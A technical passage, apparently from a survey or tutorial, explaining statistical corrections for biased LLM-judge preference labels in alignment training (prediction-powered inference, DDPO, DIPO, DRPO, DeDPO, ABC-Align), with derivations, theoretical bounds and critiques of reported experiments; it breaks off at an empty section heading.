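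A developer also cannot simply remove every effect of length. In the Chatbot Arena data that Zhang and colleagues examined, the responses people preferred averaged 192 words and the others 160. Some of that difference may reflect better answers, and some may reflect a liking for length itself. Developers need human labels to work out how much of a judge's preference people share, whether or not they fit a separate reward model. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) proposes ways to correct both DPO and IPO for the difference between the judge's preferences and people's.

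## Correcting a biased judge with a few human labels

Suppose an LLM judge compares a new policy's responses with the reference policy's on 10,000 prompts, and prefers the new policy's response 60% of the time. People have labelled another 500 comparisons of the same kind. On those 500, the judge prefers the new policy's response 61% of the time but people prefer it only 49%, so the judge overstates the win rate by 12 percentage points. Subtracting 12 from 60 gives a corrected estimate of 48%, so the new policy is probably no better than the reference.

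*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) developed this idea for scientists who have many machine predictions, of protein structures for example, and few real measurements. The predictions supply most of the data, and the measurements show how far off the predictions are. Survey statisticians already knew the simplest version as the difference estimator. The estimate is right on average however bad the predictions are, as long as the measured cases are typical of the rest and the predictor didn't learn from them.

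How much the judge helps depends on how often it disagrees with people. Write $\tilde z$ for the judge's label and $z$ for a person's, each equal to 1 for a vote for the new policy and 0 otherwise. With $N$ judge-labelled comparisons and $n$ human-labelled ones, the 95% confidence interval extends on each side of the corrected estimate by

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde z - z)}{n} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde z)}{N}}$$

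If the judge and people disagree on 20% of pairs, this comes to 3.9 points, compared with 4.4 for the 500 human labels alone. If they disagree on 40%, it comes to 5.5 points, and the developer would do better to ignore the judge. The judge's bias is 12 points in both cases.

*PPI++* (2023) removes this risk by adapting to the quality of the predictions. In the notation of Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, the estimate is the human average plus a weighted correction,

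$$\bar z_n + \lambda\left(\bar{\tilde z}_N - \bar{\tilde z}_n\right)$$

where the subscripts show which set of comparisons each average covers. A weight of $\lambda = 1$ gives the original method, and $\lambda = 0$ uses the human labels alone. The best weights in the two cases above are about 0.6 and 0.2, which bring the intervals down to 3.5 and 4.3 points.

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that correcting a judge for length without human labels can make it worse. In SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human quality scores, longer summaries tended to be better. Correcting the judge for length reduced its recovery of the top summaries from 0.52 to 0.43 over 20 articles. Comparing the judge's preferences with human labels avoids this, because it removes only the part of the judge's preference for length that people don't share.

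Training a policy requires correcting a whole loss or objective instead of a single percentage. In February 2026, Xia and colleagues proposed one such correction for DPO and another for IPO in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*.

### Correcting the DPO loss

Debiased direct preference optimisation (DDPO) starts from the ordinary DPO loss on the judge's labels. For a pair $y_1, y_2$, write $u = \beta\,h_\pi(y_1,y_2)$ for the implicit reward gap. The loss $\ell(u,z)$ is $-\log\sigma(u)$ if the label favours $y_1$ and $-\log\sigma(-u)$ if it favours $y_2$. The judge also labels the pairs that people have labelled, and DDPO subtracts the average difference between the two losses on those pairs:

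$$L_{\mathrm{DDPO}} = \frac1N\sum_{\text{judge}} \ell(u_i,\tilde z_i) \;-\; \frac1n\sum_{\text{human}} w_i\,\big[\ell(u_i,\tilde z_i) - \ell(u_i,z_i)\big]$$

The weight $w_i$ is there because a different model may have written the responses that people labelled. If $\mu$ wrote the judge-labelled responses and $\mu_H$ the human-labelled ones, the weight is a density ratio:

$$w = \frac{\mu(y_1|x)}{\mu_H(y_1|x)}\cdot\frac{\mu(y_2|x)}{\mu_H(y_2|x)}$$

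A pair gets a weight of 4 if $\mu$ is twice as likely as $\mu_H$ to produce each response. If the same model produced all the responses, every weight is 1. A developer who uses someone else's dataset may not know $\mu_H$ and would then have to estimate it. Xia and colleagues estimate it on a separate part of the data, so that errors in the weights are independent of the labels they multiply.

In the earlier example, where people prefer the short response with probability 0.7 and the judge prefers it with probability 0.4, DPO at $\beta = 1$ reproduced the judge's 0.4. With unlimited data, DDPO gives the short response probability 0.7, as DPO would if trained on human labels.

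One can see why by simplifying the correction. The losses for the two possible labels differ by exactly $u$, so

$$L_{\mathrm{DDPO}} = \frac1N\sum_{\text{judge}} \ell(u_i,\tilde z_i) \;+\; \frac1n\sum_{\text{human}} w_i\,(\tilde z_i - z_i)\,u_i$$

Pairs on which the judge and the person agree contribute nothing to the correction. Each disagreement adds a term that is linear in the gap, so it pushes the gap towards the person's choice equally hard however large the gap already is. In ordinary DPO, the push weakens as the gap grows.

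On a finite dataset, a network flexible enough to fit each pair separately can therefore lower the loss without limit by widening the implicit reward gap on pairs where the judge and a person disagree. Let $m$ be the gap in favour of the person's choice on one such pair. The correction contributes $-wm/n$ to the loss. If the pair is also in the judge-labelled set, its ordinary loss rises with $m$, but at a rate of at most $1/N$. With $n = 2{,}000$ human labels, $N = 8{,}000$ judge labels and $w = 1$, the correction falls at least four times as fast as the ordinary loss rises. If the pair is only in the human-labelled set, no ordinary loss term offsets the correction.

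Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, use nearly the same loss to fine-tune image generators. In their version the judge labels every pair, including those that people have labelled, and all the weights are 1. They show that the result is ordinary DPO with altered labels. A pair without a human label keeps the judge's label, and a pair with one gets the target

$$\tilde z + \frac{N}{n}\,(z - \tilde z)$$

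where $N$ now counts all the pairs. If people have labelled a quarter of them, the factor is 4. When the judge's label is 1 and the person's is 0, the target is $-3$. No probability can match this, so the gap keeps growing.

The corrected target is right on average but can be far off for any one label. Consider​ing only the short and long responses from before, with plenty of judge labels but one human label, the target for the short response is 0.4 if the judge and the person agree, 1.4 if only the person prefers the short response, and $-0.6$ if only the judge does. If they decide independently, these outcomes have probabilities of 46%, 42% and 12%. The target correctly averages 0.7, but it falls outside 0 to 1 more than half the time.

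Chowdhury and colleagues' correction for random flips had the same weakness. Xia and colleagues avoid it in their theory by assuming that the implicit rewards stay within fixed limits, which bounds how much each disagreement can lower the loss. In practice a developer has to impose such a limit or stop training early. IPO's squared loss would help somewhat. With the same correction and $N/n = 4$, a disputed pair that also appears in the judge's data would have a finite optimal gap, because the squared term eventually outgrows the linear one, but that gap would be seven times IPO's usual target.

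### Correcting the estimated win rate

Debiased identity preference optimisation (DIPO) doesn't use IPO's squared loss. It goes back to the objective behind it, total preference minus the KL penalty, with the reference policy as the opponent. Training starts from the reference policy and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of prompts. For each, sample one response from the current policy and two from the reference policy.
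2. Ask the judge for the probability that the current policy's response is better than each of the other two, and average. If the judge gives only verdicts, ask it several times.
3. Estimate the judge's error from the human-labelled pairs and subtract it.
4. Adjust the policy to raise the corrected estimate minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence.

The third step needs density ratios, because the people compared responses from $\mu_H$, not from the current policy and the reference policy. The estimated error is

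$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\tilde z_i - z_i)\,\big[\rho(y_1,y_2) - \rho(y_2,y_1)\big], \qquad \rho(y,y') = \frac{\pi(y|x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'|x)}{\mu_H(y|x)\,\mu_H(y'|x)}$$

Here $\rho(y,y')$ measures how much more common the pair would be if the current policy had written $y$ and the reference policy had written $y'$. Each human-labelled pair counts twice, once with each response as $y$.

Suppose the current policy gives the short response a probability of 0.8, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $\mu_H$ are uniform. People would prefer the current policy to the reference 56% of the time, but the judge's estimate is 47%. For a pair with the short response first and the long one second, $\rho(y_1,y_2)$ is 1.6 and $\rho(y_2,y_1)$ is 0.4. Such pairs make up a quarter of the human data, and on average the judge's label is 0.3 too low. They contribute $\tfrac12 \times 0.25 \times (-0.3) \times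 1.2 = -0.045$ to the estimated error. Pairs in the opposite order contribute the same amount, and pairs of identical responses contribute nothing, so the total is $-0.09$. Subtracting this from 0.47 gives 0.56. Without the correction, DIPO would have moved the policy away from the short response, which people prefer.

The ratios can be very large for real text. If the current policy makes each token of a 200-token response 5% more likely than $\mu_H$ does, the ratio for the whole response is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000, and a single human label can outweigh all the others. Xia and colleagues clip the ratios to a fixed range, which keeps the estimate stable but leaves part of the bias uncorrected whenever a ratio exceeds the limit. Their theorems assume that no ratio exceeds it.

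DDPO has less of this problem. Its weights compare two fixed models, so the developer computes them only once. If people label a random sample of the judge's pairs, the weights are all 1. Pham and colleagues usually sampled pairs at random and found little gain from unequal weights. DIPO's ratios include the current policy, so they have to be recomputed as it changes, even if one model wrote all the data.

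The weights in both methods adjust for who wrote the responses but not for which prompts they answer. The correction can therefore miss the shift that Du and colleagues warn about, in which errors on coding and medical prompts cancel out in a balanced sample but not in the judge's data. If the judge's error is +10 points on coding and −10 on medicine, and 90% of its prompts are about coding, a bias of 8 points remains. In general, the missing term is the judge's error multiplied by (density ratio − 1). A developer who knew the mix of topics could correct the 8-point bias by adding prompt weights of 1.8 for coding and 0.2 for medicine.

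DIPO's formulas also assume that the judge's preference doesn't depend on the order of the responses. If the judge adds 5 points to whichever response comes first, and the developer always puts the current policy's response first, the judge's estimate will be 5 points too high. In the human-labelled pairs either response can come first, so the 5 points cancel out of the estimated error and the correction doesn't remove them from the final estimate. Showing the judge each pair in both orders fixes this. A constant bonus would only shift every policy's estimate equally, but a bonus that depends on the responses could also distort training.

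### Double robustness

DIPO is doubly robust, meaning that it stays consistent if either the judge's preference probabilities or the developer's estimate of $\mu_H$, which sets the weights, is right. If the judge's probabilities are right, its labels differ from people's only by chance, so the correction averages to zero whatever the weights. If the weights are right, the correction removes the judge's error, however large.

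When both are wrong, the error in the estimate is the product of the two errors. In the example above, suppose the developer believes that $\mu_H$ produces the short response 60% of the time instead of 50%. The relevant weights are then 4% too large. The judge's error is 9 points, and 4% of that is about 0.4 points, so the corrected estimate is 56.4% instead of 56%.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, had already built a method on this principle, called doubly robust preference optimisation (DRPO). Their developer has one set of human comparisons, with both responses drawn from the reference policy, and some preference model $\hat g$. For each comparison, the estimate of total preference is

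$$\frac12\sum_{a=1}^{2}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(x,y,y_a)\big] + \frac12\left[\frac{\pi(y_1|x)}{\hat\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1|x)} - \frac{\pi(y_2|x)}{\hat\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2|x)}\right]\big(z - \hat g(x,y_1,y_2)\big)$$

The first term is the model's prediction, and the second uses the human labels to correct it. If the human-labelled responses came from the reference policy, DIPO's ratios reduce to the same form.

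The methods differ mainly in which prompts the predictions cover. DIPO's judge evaluates as many new prompts as the developer's budget allows, while DRPO makes its predictions on the human-labelled prompts. DRPO also allows for the developer not knowing which model wrote the responses, in which case the developer can compute an estimate, $\hat\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, by fine-tuning a language model on them. DRPO subtracts the model's predicted probability from the human label, whereas DIPO subtracts a single verdict from the judge, which adds noise. On the short–long pair, the variance of the difference is 0.21 with the probability and 0.45 with an independent verdict. Xia and colleagues note that averaging several verdicts reduces this extra variance.

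Both methods use a model of preferences. DIPO queries its judge throughout training, much as two-stage RLHF queries its reward model, and the judge may itself be a network that scores each response separately. Xu and colleagues likewise allow $\hat g$ to be a Bradley–Terry reward model. Unlike in RLHF, however, a fitted reward serves here as a first guess that the human labels can correct, even if no scoring of responses could describe people's preferences.

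In the A-B-C cycle, for example, with the earlier reference probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, a policy that always answers C wins 78% of the time, but the equal Bradley–Terry scores predict 50%. In DRPO, the human labels add the missing 28 points on average.

The correction takes a lot of labels, though, because C has a density ratio of 10 and only 18% of comparisons between two reference responses involve C and something else. With 1,000 comparisons, the 95% interval extends 6.3 points on each side. If people instead compared the new policy directly with the reference, 1,000 labels would narrow that to 2.6 points. Old labels can replace new ones, but here it takes about six to replace one.

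DIPO and DRPO also avoid the error that IPO's squared loss can cause when the policy network is limited, because they directly maximize the corrected win rate minus the penalty over the available policies. But unlike DDPO and DeDPO, they need fresh samples throughout training.

### What the theorems guarantee

For DDPO, Xia and colleagues compare the trained policy with the one that DPO would learn from unlimited human labels. They prove that its average true reward is lower by at most an amount of order

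$$\frac{1}{\beta\epsilon}\left(\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}} + \sqrt{\nu}\,\|\hat w - w\|\right)$$

Here $v$ measures the complexity of the policy class, $\nu$ is the rate at which the judge's label differs from a person's, $\hat w$ is the estimated weight, and $\epsilon$ is a lower limit on certain probabilities. For DIPO, they prove that the win rate against the reference policy falls short of the optimum by at most an amount of order

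$$\beta + \sqrt{v\left(\frac1n + \frac1N\right)} + v\left(\frac1n+\frac1N\right) + \left\|\frac{\mu_H}{\hat\mu_H} - 1\right\|\cdot\|\tilde g - g\|$$

| | DDPO | DIPO |
|---|---|---|
| The bound limits the loss of | True reward | Win rate against the reference policy |
| The policy network must express | The true reward, as an implicit reward | The optimal policy |
| Preferences must follow Bradley–Terry | Yes | No |
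| Coverage | Every response has a reference probability of at least $\epsilon$; density ratios also have a lower limit | The ratios $\pi/\mu_H$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\mu_H$ lie between $\epsilon$ and $1/\epsilon$ |
| The judge's error must vanish | No | Yes, as the theorem is stated |

The two bounds are not directly comparable because they measure different things. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model holds, the reference policy's responses score 0, and two trained policies write responses that score 5 and 10. The second policy's reward is twice as high, but their win rates against the reference are 99.3% and 99.995%. A policy can therefore lose a lot of reward while losing almost nothing in win rate. The bounds also depend differently on the penalty strength $\beta$, since a small $\beta$ weakens DDPO's guarantee and strengthens DIPO's.

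DDPO's coverage condition is very strong because it requires every response to have at least some minimum reference probability. Probabilities add up to 1, so if that minimum is one in a million, a prompt can have at most a million responses. The bound then contains a factor of a million. DIPO's condition is weaker because it limits only ratios, but a ratio of 17,000 would still require an $\epsilon$ below 0.00006.

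The human-data term in DDPO's bound shrinks as the disagreement rate $\nu$ falls. At $\nu = 0.04$, it is a fifth as large as at $\nu = 1$. DIPO's bound has no such factor. However, people disagree with each other, so even the best possible judge disagrees with some of them. If people split 70 to 30 on a pair, a judge that always picks the majority's choice disagrees with 30% of the human labels. DDPO's assumptions keep $\nu$ above zero. If reward gaps never exceed 3, the Bradley–Terry model implies that at least 4.7% of people take the minority side on every pair.

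In DDPO's loss, as in DIPO's, wrong weights do harm only in proportion to the judge's error, although Xia and colleagues present the product in DIPO's bound as an important difference between the two methods. If $\tilde g = g$, DDPO's correction averages zero under any weights that don't depend on the labels. DDPO's bound doesn't show this because it uses $\nu$, which stays positive even when the judge's probabilities are perfect.

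Xia and colleagues prove that DIPO's estimate of total preference has a smaller mean squared error than an estimate from human labels alone. With far more judge labels than human ones, it reaches the semiparametric efficiency bound, the lowest error that any well-behaved estimator can achieve in large samples. Both results require the judge's error $\|\tilde g - g\|$ to shrink to zero as the data grow. The judge itself must therefore improve, because collecting more labels from the same biased judge doesn't reduce its error.

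When the judge's bias is fixed, DIPO's estimate can still converge to the true value if the developer knows $\mu_H$ exactly, but it may be less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone. The opening example showed this for a judge that disagreed with people on 40% of pairs.

Xu and colleagues state double robustness more directly. If either $\hat g$ or $\hat\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is exactly right and $\beta$ shrinks to zero, DRPO's loss of total preference goes to zero as the number of human labels grows. Their bound on this loss has the same form as DIPO's without the $N$ terms. It compares the trained policy with the best one the network can express, so the network needn't be able to express the ideal policy.

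The paper also compares DRPO with two-stage RLHF and DPO when the Bradley–Terry model holds. The bounds for all three methods include terms that depend on the amount of data and on $\beta$. The bound for two-stage RLHF also contains the error in the reward, the bound for DPO contains the error in the reference policy, and the bound for DRPO contains the product of the two errors. If both errors are 0.1, the product is 0.01. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that DRPO does better.

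The comparison also puts DPO at a disadvantage by assuming that the reference policy generated the responses being compared. DPO's derivation uses the reference policy only in the KL penalty, and a developer normally has a copy of that policy. Someone else's model could therefore have generated the responses without introducing this kind of error.

For DeDPO, Pham and colleagues prove that the corrected loss equals the human-label loss on average. They also state informally that the squared error of the trained model is at most of order

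$$\frac1N + \|\tilde g - g\|^4$$

where $N$ again counts all the pairs and the norm is an average of fourth powers. A judge error of 0.1 would add only about 0.0001, ignoring constants. One condition is that the judge didn't learn from the data used to train the policy. If the model in training also acts as the judge, it can memorise the human labels, and the disagreements that drive the correction disappear. The judge will still make mistakes on the other pairs. DDPO and DIPO would have the same problem with a judge that had seen the human labels before, as a language model may have done if they come from a public dataset.

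### How far a few human labels can go

The $1/N$ in DeDPO's bound is misleading unless the share of human labels stays fixed, because judge labels can't generally replace human ones. Frankel and colleagues prove that for unbiased corrections of this family, the variance can't fall below a floor proportional to $1/n$, however many judge labels the developer adds. The only exception is a judge whose gradients correlate perfectly with those from human labels.

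In the opening example with 20% disagreement, the best-weighted interval extends 3.5 points on each side with 10,000 judge labels. With unlimited judge labels, it would still extend 3.4 points, and the 500 human labels combined with the judge would be about as precise as 810 human labels alone.

DDPO and DeDPO don't reach the floor in general, because they don't adjust to the judge's quality. When all density ratios are 1, DDPO sets the weight $\lambda$ from the start of this section to 1. DeDPO sets it to the share of pairs without a human label, which is 0.75 if people have labelled a quarter of the pairs. The best weight was about 0.2 for estimating a win rate with a judge that disagrees on 40% of pairs.

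A variant called DIPO+ gives human labels more influence by adding an estimate based only on those labels to DIPO's estimate. Xia and colleagues give the two estimates equal weight, which roughly halves the judge's contribution relative to the total. If $\beta$ stays the same, adding the estimates also doubles the importance of the win rate relative to the KL penalty, so DIPO+ may behave differently from DIPO for a reason unrelated to bias.

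Frankel and colleagues get below the floor by leaving some of the bias in. Their method, ABC-Align, removes a fraction $a$ of the judge's bias from each gradient. If $B$ is the size of the bias and $S/n$ is the variance floor, the best fraction with plenty of judge labels is

$$a = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

In the opening example, where $B = 0.12$ and $S$ is about 0.154, this correction removes 98% of the bias with 500 human labels and 65% with 20. The typical error with 20 labels is 7.1 points, compared with 8.8 for the best unbiased estimate.

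This calculation assumes the bias is known. With 20 labels, the estimate of a 12-point bias has a standard error of nearly 10 points, so the developer can hardly tell a badly biased judge from an unbiased one. ABC-Align estimates the quantities it needs from each batch during training, and Frankel and colleagues prove that its choices come close, on average over many steps, to the best fixed setting. However, reusing the same 20 labels at every step would add no new information about what people prefer.

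## How the corrected methods perform in experiments

In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia and colleagues tested DDPO and DIPO on data with both the judge's labels and the true ones. In most tests, they simulated the judge's errors by reversing 40% of the labels in a preference dataset at random, then restored the true labels for a random 20% of the pairs. The uncorrected methods train on this mixture as if all its labels were equally reliable, although about 32% are wrong. As an upper benchmark, the researchers trained the same methods on only the true labels.

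GPT-Neo, a model with 125 million parameters, continued film reviews in a positive tone. Qwen2.5-1.5B summarised forum posts and answered single queries from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. In two further tests, a second language model supplied the judge's labels instead of random flips. People rarely supplied the "true" labels:

| Test | Judge's labels | True labels | Final evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
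| Sentiment, both methods | Random flips | GPT-4o-mini | Sentiment classifier |
| Summaries and dialogue, DDPO | Random flips | People | GPT-4o-mini |
| Summaries and dialogue, DIPO | Random flips | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-1.7B |
| Dialogue with a weak labeller, DDPO | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-30B |
| Summaries with a weak labeller, DIPO | Qwen3-30B | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-20b |

The next table gives the win rates in per cent. "IPO" here means DIPO without its correction, and it samples new responses during training. "Sampled IPO" is the squared loss on a fixed dataset, also uncorrected. The numbers after the task names are sampling temperatures, and higher temperatures make responses more random.

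| Test | DPO | DDPO | DPO, true labels | IPO | Sampled IPO | DIPO | DIPO+ | IPO, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 83.9 | 93.3 | 96.1 | 79.9 | 86.8 | 87.4 | 89.6 | 96.4 |
| Summaries, 0.1 | 65.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 | 66.2 | 73.1 | 71.7 | 77.6 | 85.3 |
| Summaries, 1.0 | 45.5 | 63.9 | 62.1 | 54.7 | 61.5 | 60.0 | 68.1 | 83.9 |
| Dialogue, 0.1 | 55.3 | 67.1 | 68.0 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.3 | 60.5 | 64.8 |
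| Dialogue, 0.7 | 59.0 | 68.7 | 68.5 | 57.4 | 60.0 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 69.2 |
| Weak labeller, dialogue, 0.1 | 72.3 | 79.1 | 83.7 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Weak labeller, dialogue, 0.7 | 74.5 | 79.8 | 84.5 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Weak labeller, summaries, 0.1 | – | – | – | 77.6 | 76.7 | 79.0 | 82.4 | 84.3 |
| Weak labeller, summaries, 1.0 | – | – | – | 65.5 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 73.1 | 82.7 |

The sentiment figures are win rates against the starting model. The paper's text describes the other figures in the same way, but its table captions identify the opponents as responses from the test data. The captions must be right, because the starting model itself wins only 30% of the time on summaries at temperature 1.0.

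Both corrections beat their uncorrected counterparts in every row. On flipped labels, DDPO closed at least 77% of the gap between DPO on mixed labels and DPO on true labels, and twice it slightly outperformed the latter. DIPO closed between 12% and 46% of the corresponding gap.

These figures don't show that DDPO is the better method. Xia and colleagues trained DDPO for three epochs on sentiment and two on summaries, but DIPO for only one because generating new responses is slow. They also restricted DIPO's dialogue test to responses of at most 32 tokens. Win rates also depend on the evaluator. At temperature 0.1, the starting summariser wins 47.8% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o-mini, 53.5% of those judged by Qwen3-1.7B and 55.6% of those judged by gpt-oss-20b.

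### What the flipped labels leave open

Random label flips are easy to repair because, as shown earlier, lowering $\beta$ undoes their effect on IPO's optimum, and approximately on DPO's. With 32% of labels flipped, a developer would divide IPO's $\beta$ by 2.8. Xia and colleagues ran the DDPO comparisons with default settings, so tuning alone may provide some of the correction's advantage.

The tables also lack an obvious baseline, which is DPO trained on only the 20% of pairs with true labels. At a 40% flip rate, one clean label is worth about 25 flipped ones. Xia and colleagues had four flipped labels for each clean one, so even the best use of them could add only about a sixth to the information in the clean labels. DDPO doesn't make the best use of them because it always applies the full correction. With $n$ clean labels and $4n$ flipped ones, its estimate of an evenly split preference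 has variance

$$\frac{0.40}{n} + \frac{0.25}{4n} \approx \frac{0.46}{n}$$

compared with $0.25/n$ for the clean labels alone. So a model trained only on the clean labels might well have matched DDPO.

The results for sampled IPO raise a similar doubt about DIPO. Sampled IPO does not correct for the judge's errors, yet it beat DIPO in four of the seven rows that include both. In the sentiment test, DIPO led by 0.6 points, which is within the sampling error for 5,000 prompts. In the weak-labeller test, sampled IPO beat even DIPO+ on summaries at temperature 1.0.

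The loss that Xia and colleagues print for sampled IPO may explain part of this. Its target for the log-ratio gap is $1/\beta$, whereas the derivation gives $\frac{1}{2\beta}$. Doubling the target has the same effect as halving $\beta$. If the experiments used the printed loss with the same $\beta$ as the other methods, sampled IPO had an advantage in undoing the flips. It would also have produced a more concentrated policy, which should lose less at high temperatures. In the weak-labeller test, sampled IPO lost 2 points when the temperature was raised, and DIPO lost 11. With flipped labels, however, both lost about 12 points, so the larger target can't fully explain the results.

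### A weaker model as the judge

Only the last four rows of the table test errors that depend on what the responses contain. In the dialogue test, the two Qwen3 models agreed on 62% of pairs, so the judge was wrong about as often as in the flip tests. DDPO closed 53% to 60% of the gap, less than it did with flips, but the errors also hurt uncorrected DPO less. At temperature 0.1, uncorrected DPO kept 68% of the improvement that true labels would have given, compared with 47% in the flip test. This may be because the two models disagreed mostly about close pairs, where a wrong label does little harm.

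In DIPO's test, the judge agreed with the "true" labels 78% of the time. DIPO closed 21% of the gap at the low temperature and 13% at the high one. DIPO+, which relies more on the true labels, closed 71% and 44%. This suggests that much of the improvement came from those labels, although DIPO+'s weaker KL penalty may also have helped.

Qwen3-30B stood in for people in one of these tests and served as the poor judge in the other. Xia and colleagues switched its role after finding, to their surprise, that the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B labelled summaries well. The tests therefore show that the corrections can move a policy from one model's preferences towards another's, but not how well they would remove a judge's preference for Markdown or long answers.

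### Systematic errors in image preferences

Pham and colleagues included the human-only baseline that Xia and colleagues left out. They fine-tuned two open image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL, on 5,000 image pairs. People labelled a quarter of the pairs, and a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, labelled the rest. The table shows PickScore, an automatic rating from a model trained on human choices between images, for two training datasets.

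| Training | FiFA, SD 1.5 | FiFA, SDXL | HPDv2, SD 1.5 | HPDv2, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 1,250 human labels only | 21.76 | 22.57 | 21.61 | 22.48 |
| DPO, human and Qwen labels mixed | 21.71 | 22.61 | 21.69 | 22.52 |
| DeDPO, the same labels | 21.91 | 22.83 | 21.66 | 22.55 |
| DPO, 5,000 human labels | 21.88 | 22.84 | 21.61 | 22.53 |

DeDPO beat the human-only baseline in all four columns, so adding the judge's labels helped here. The differences are small, but DeDPO's score had a standard deviation of only about 0.01 over 15 test runs with different random seeds. The HPDv2 columns provide little evidence, because quadrupling the human labels hardly helped there either.

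The judge, Qwen, made systematic errors. It favoured images that kept to the artistic style in the prompt, such as "painting", while people leaned towards photorealistic images and often overlooked missing details. To compare these errors with random ones, Pham and colleagues then flipped 20% of the true labels, which matches Qwen's rate of disagreement with people. They ran this comparison on the FiFA data with the smaller generator.

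| Judge's labels | DPO | IPO | Label smoothing | DeDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 21.71 | 21.52 | 21.64 | 21.91 |
| 20% random flips | 21.49 | 21.51 | 21.62 | 21.72 |

Label smoothing is the conservative DPO described earlier. As in Xia and colleagues' dialogue tests, random flips harmed plain DPO more than a real model's errors did. IPO hardly changed, but it was the worst method on Qwen's labels and no better than label smoothing on the flips, so dropping the Bradley–Terry assumption didn't make it robust to a biased judge. With random flips, DeDPO's 21.72 is slightly below DPO's 21.76 with the human labels alone.

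A much worse judge tests the correction more clearly. The labels from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text, matched people's only about half the time. In three of the four combinations of dataset and generator, DeDPO with CLIP's labels scored within 0.04 of the human-only baseline, as one would expect if the correction cancels the effect of a useless judge. In the fourth it scored 21.90, which is 0.14 above the baseline of 21.76. A judge no better than chance shouldn't help that much unless its mistakes follow a pattern that the human labels reveal. The larger corrected targets may also have changed training in ways unrelated to bias.

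More judge labels didn't help DeDPO. Using about 1,200 human labels, it had a PickScore of 21.91 with 3,800 judge labels and 21.89 with 98,800. This fits Frankel and colleagues' result that the human labels set a floor on the variance.

Gemini 2.5 Flash compared SDXL images for 200 prompts. It chose the DeDPO model's image in about 57% of cases, and the image from a DPO model trained with four times as many human labels in about 30%. PickScore rates the two models as equal. Gemini may share Qwen's bias toward images that follow the prompt closely. If so, the comparison partly rewards the bias that DeDPO is supposed to remove.

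### Wrong reward models and wrong reference policies

Xu and colleagues tested how DRPO performs when a developer's preference model or reference policy is wrong. They first checked its estimate of total preference on film reviews, using a sentiment classifier to define the true preferences. The policy being evaluated beat the reference 68.1% of the time. For a wrong preference model they used random numbers between 0 and 1, and for a wrong reference policy they used GPT-Neo before fine-tuning. Over 500 simulations, the estimate's error became small with a moderately large sample if either the preference model or the reference policy was right. If both were wrong, the error stayed large and barely improved beyond 800 comparisons.

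This confirms double robustness for measuring a policy, but training uses a cruder version of the estimate. Xu and colleagues capped the density ratios at 2.5 in training, whereas in the measurement test they capped them at 100 when the reference policy was right and at 40 when it was wrong. If the new policy becomes ten times as likely as the reference to produce some response, the training cap gives the human labels on that response only a quarter of the weight the theory requires.

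They then trained models on human comparisons of summaries and dialogue responses, with GPT-4o-mini as the evaluator. One version of DRPO used the same Bradley–Terry reward model as PPO, and another used a pairwise preference model. For each task, all the preference models used the same base model and data, so none had extra information about people's preferences.

On summaries, both versions clearly beat DPO and PPO. The reference policy for this task came from a different dataset and was probably wrong, which may have hurt DPO. GPT-4o-mini was also instructed to prefer the shorter summary if it kept the main idea, so the result partly measures brevity.

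The dialogue test bears more directly on the value of a fitted reward. Training the reward model for longer led PPO to repeat high-scoring tokens, so Xu and colleagues kept the version from the first epoch, which was 72.1% accurate. When both methods used this reward model, DRPO beat PPO 57% of the time. Using the reward as a first guess and correcting it with the labels therefore worked better than relying on it alone. But this version of DRPO only matched DPO, and the version with the pairwise model did best. Xu and colleagues tuned PPO more thoroughly than DRPO, which makes DRPO's win over PPO more convincing. The test did not include IPO or a biased judge.

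### Other ways to combine human and judge labels

Du and colleagues' Chatbot Arena tests have the most realistic labels because they use real human votes. They fitted rewards with 32 to 512 new human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels, and measured regret, the loss from following the fitted reward instead of one fitted to separate human data. Using only the new human labels gave an average regret of 0.018. Adding judge labels on randomly chosen pairs, and modelling the judge's bias, reduced it to 0.005. Accuracy at predicting human choices rose only from 56.8% to 58.2%.

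A biased judge can help when human labels are very scarce, but every method relied on 8,575 earlier comparisons with both human and judge labels to learn the judge's bias. The policies only chose among existing responses, and Du and colleagues didn't train a language model.

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, use the human labels earlier in the process. They fit a small Bradley–Terry reward model to 20% or 30% of the human labels and let it label the remaining pairs. They then train a larger model with DPO, IPO or Chowdhury and colleagues' loss, multiplying each pair's loss by

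$$2\,\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big) - 1$$

where $r$ is the small model's score. A pair on which the small model is 55% sure gets a weight of 0.10, and one on which it is 97% sure gets 0.94.

Afzali and colleagues report that on HH-RLHF, DPO with these weights and 30% of the human labels outperformed ordinary DPO with all of them. The weights help if the small model's mistakes are mostly on close pairs, but they make things worse if it is confidently wrong, for example because it greatly overrates Markdown. No human label corrects such errors afterwards. The evidence is also limited to single runs scored by another reward model, which might favour policies trained on a reward model's consistent labels over those trained on people's less consistent choices.

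### The missing experiment

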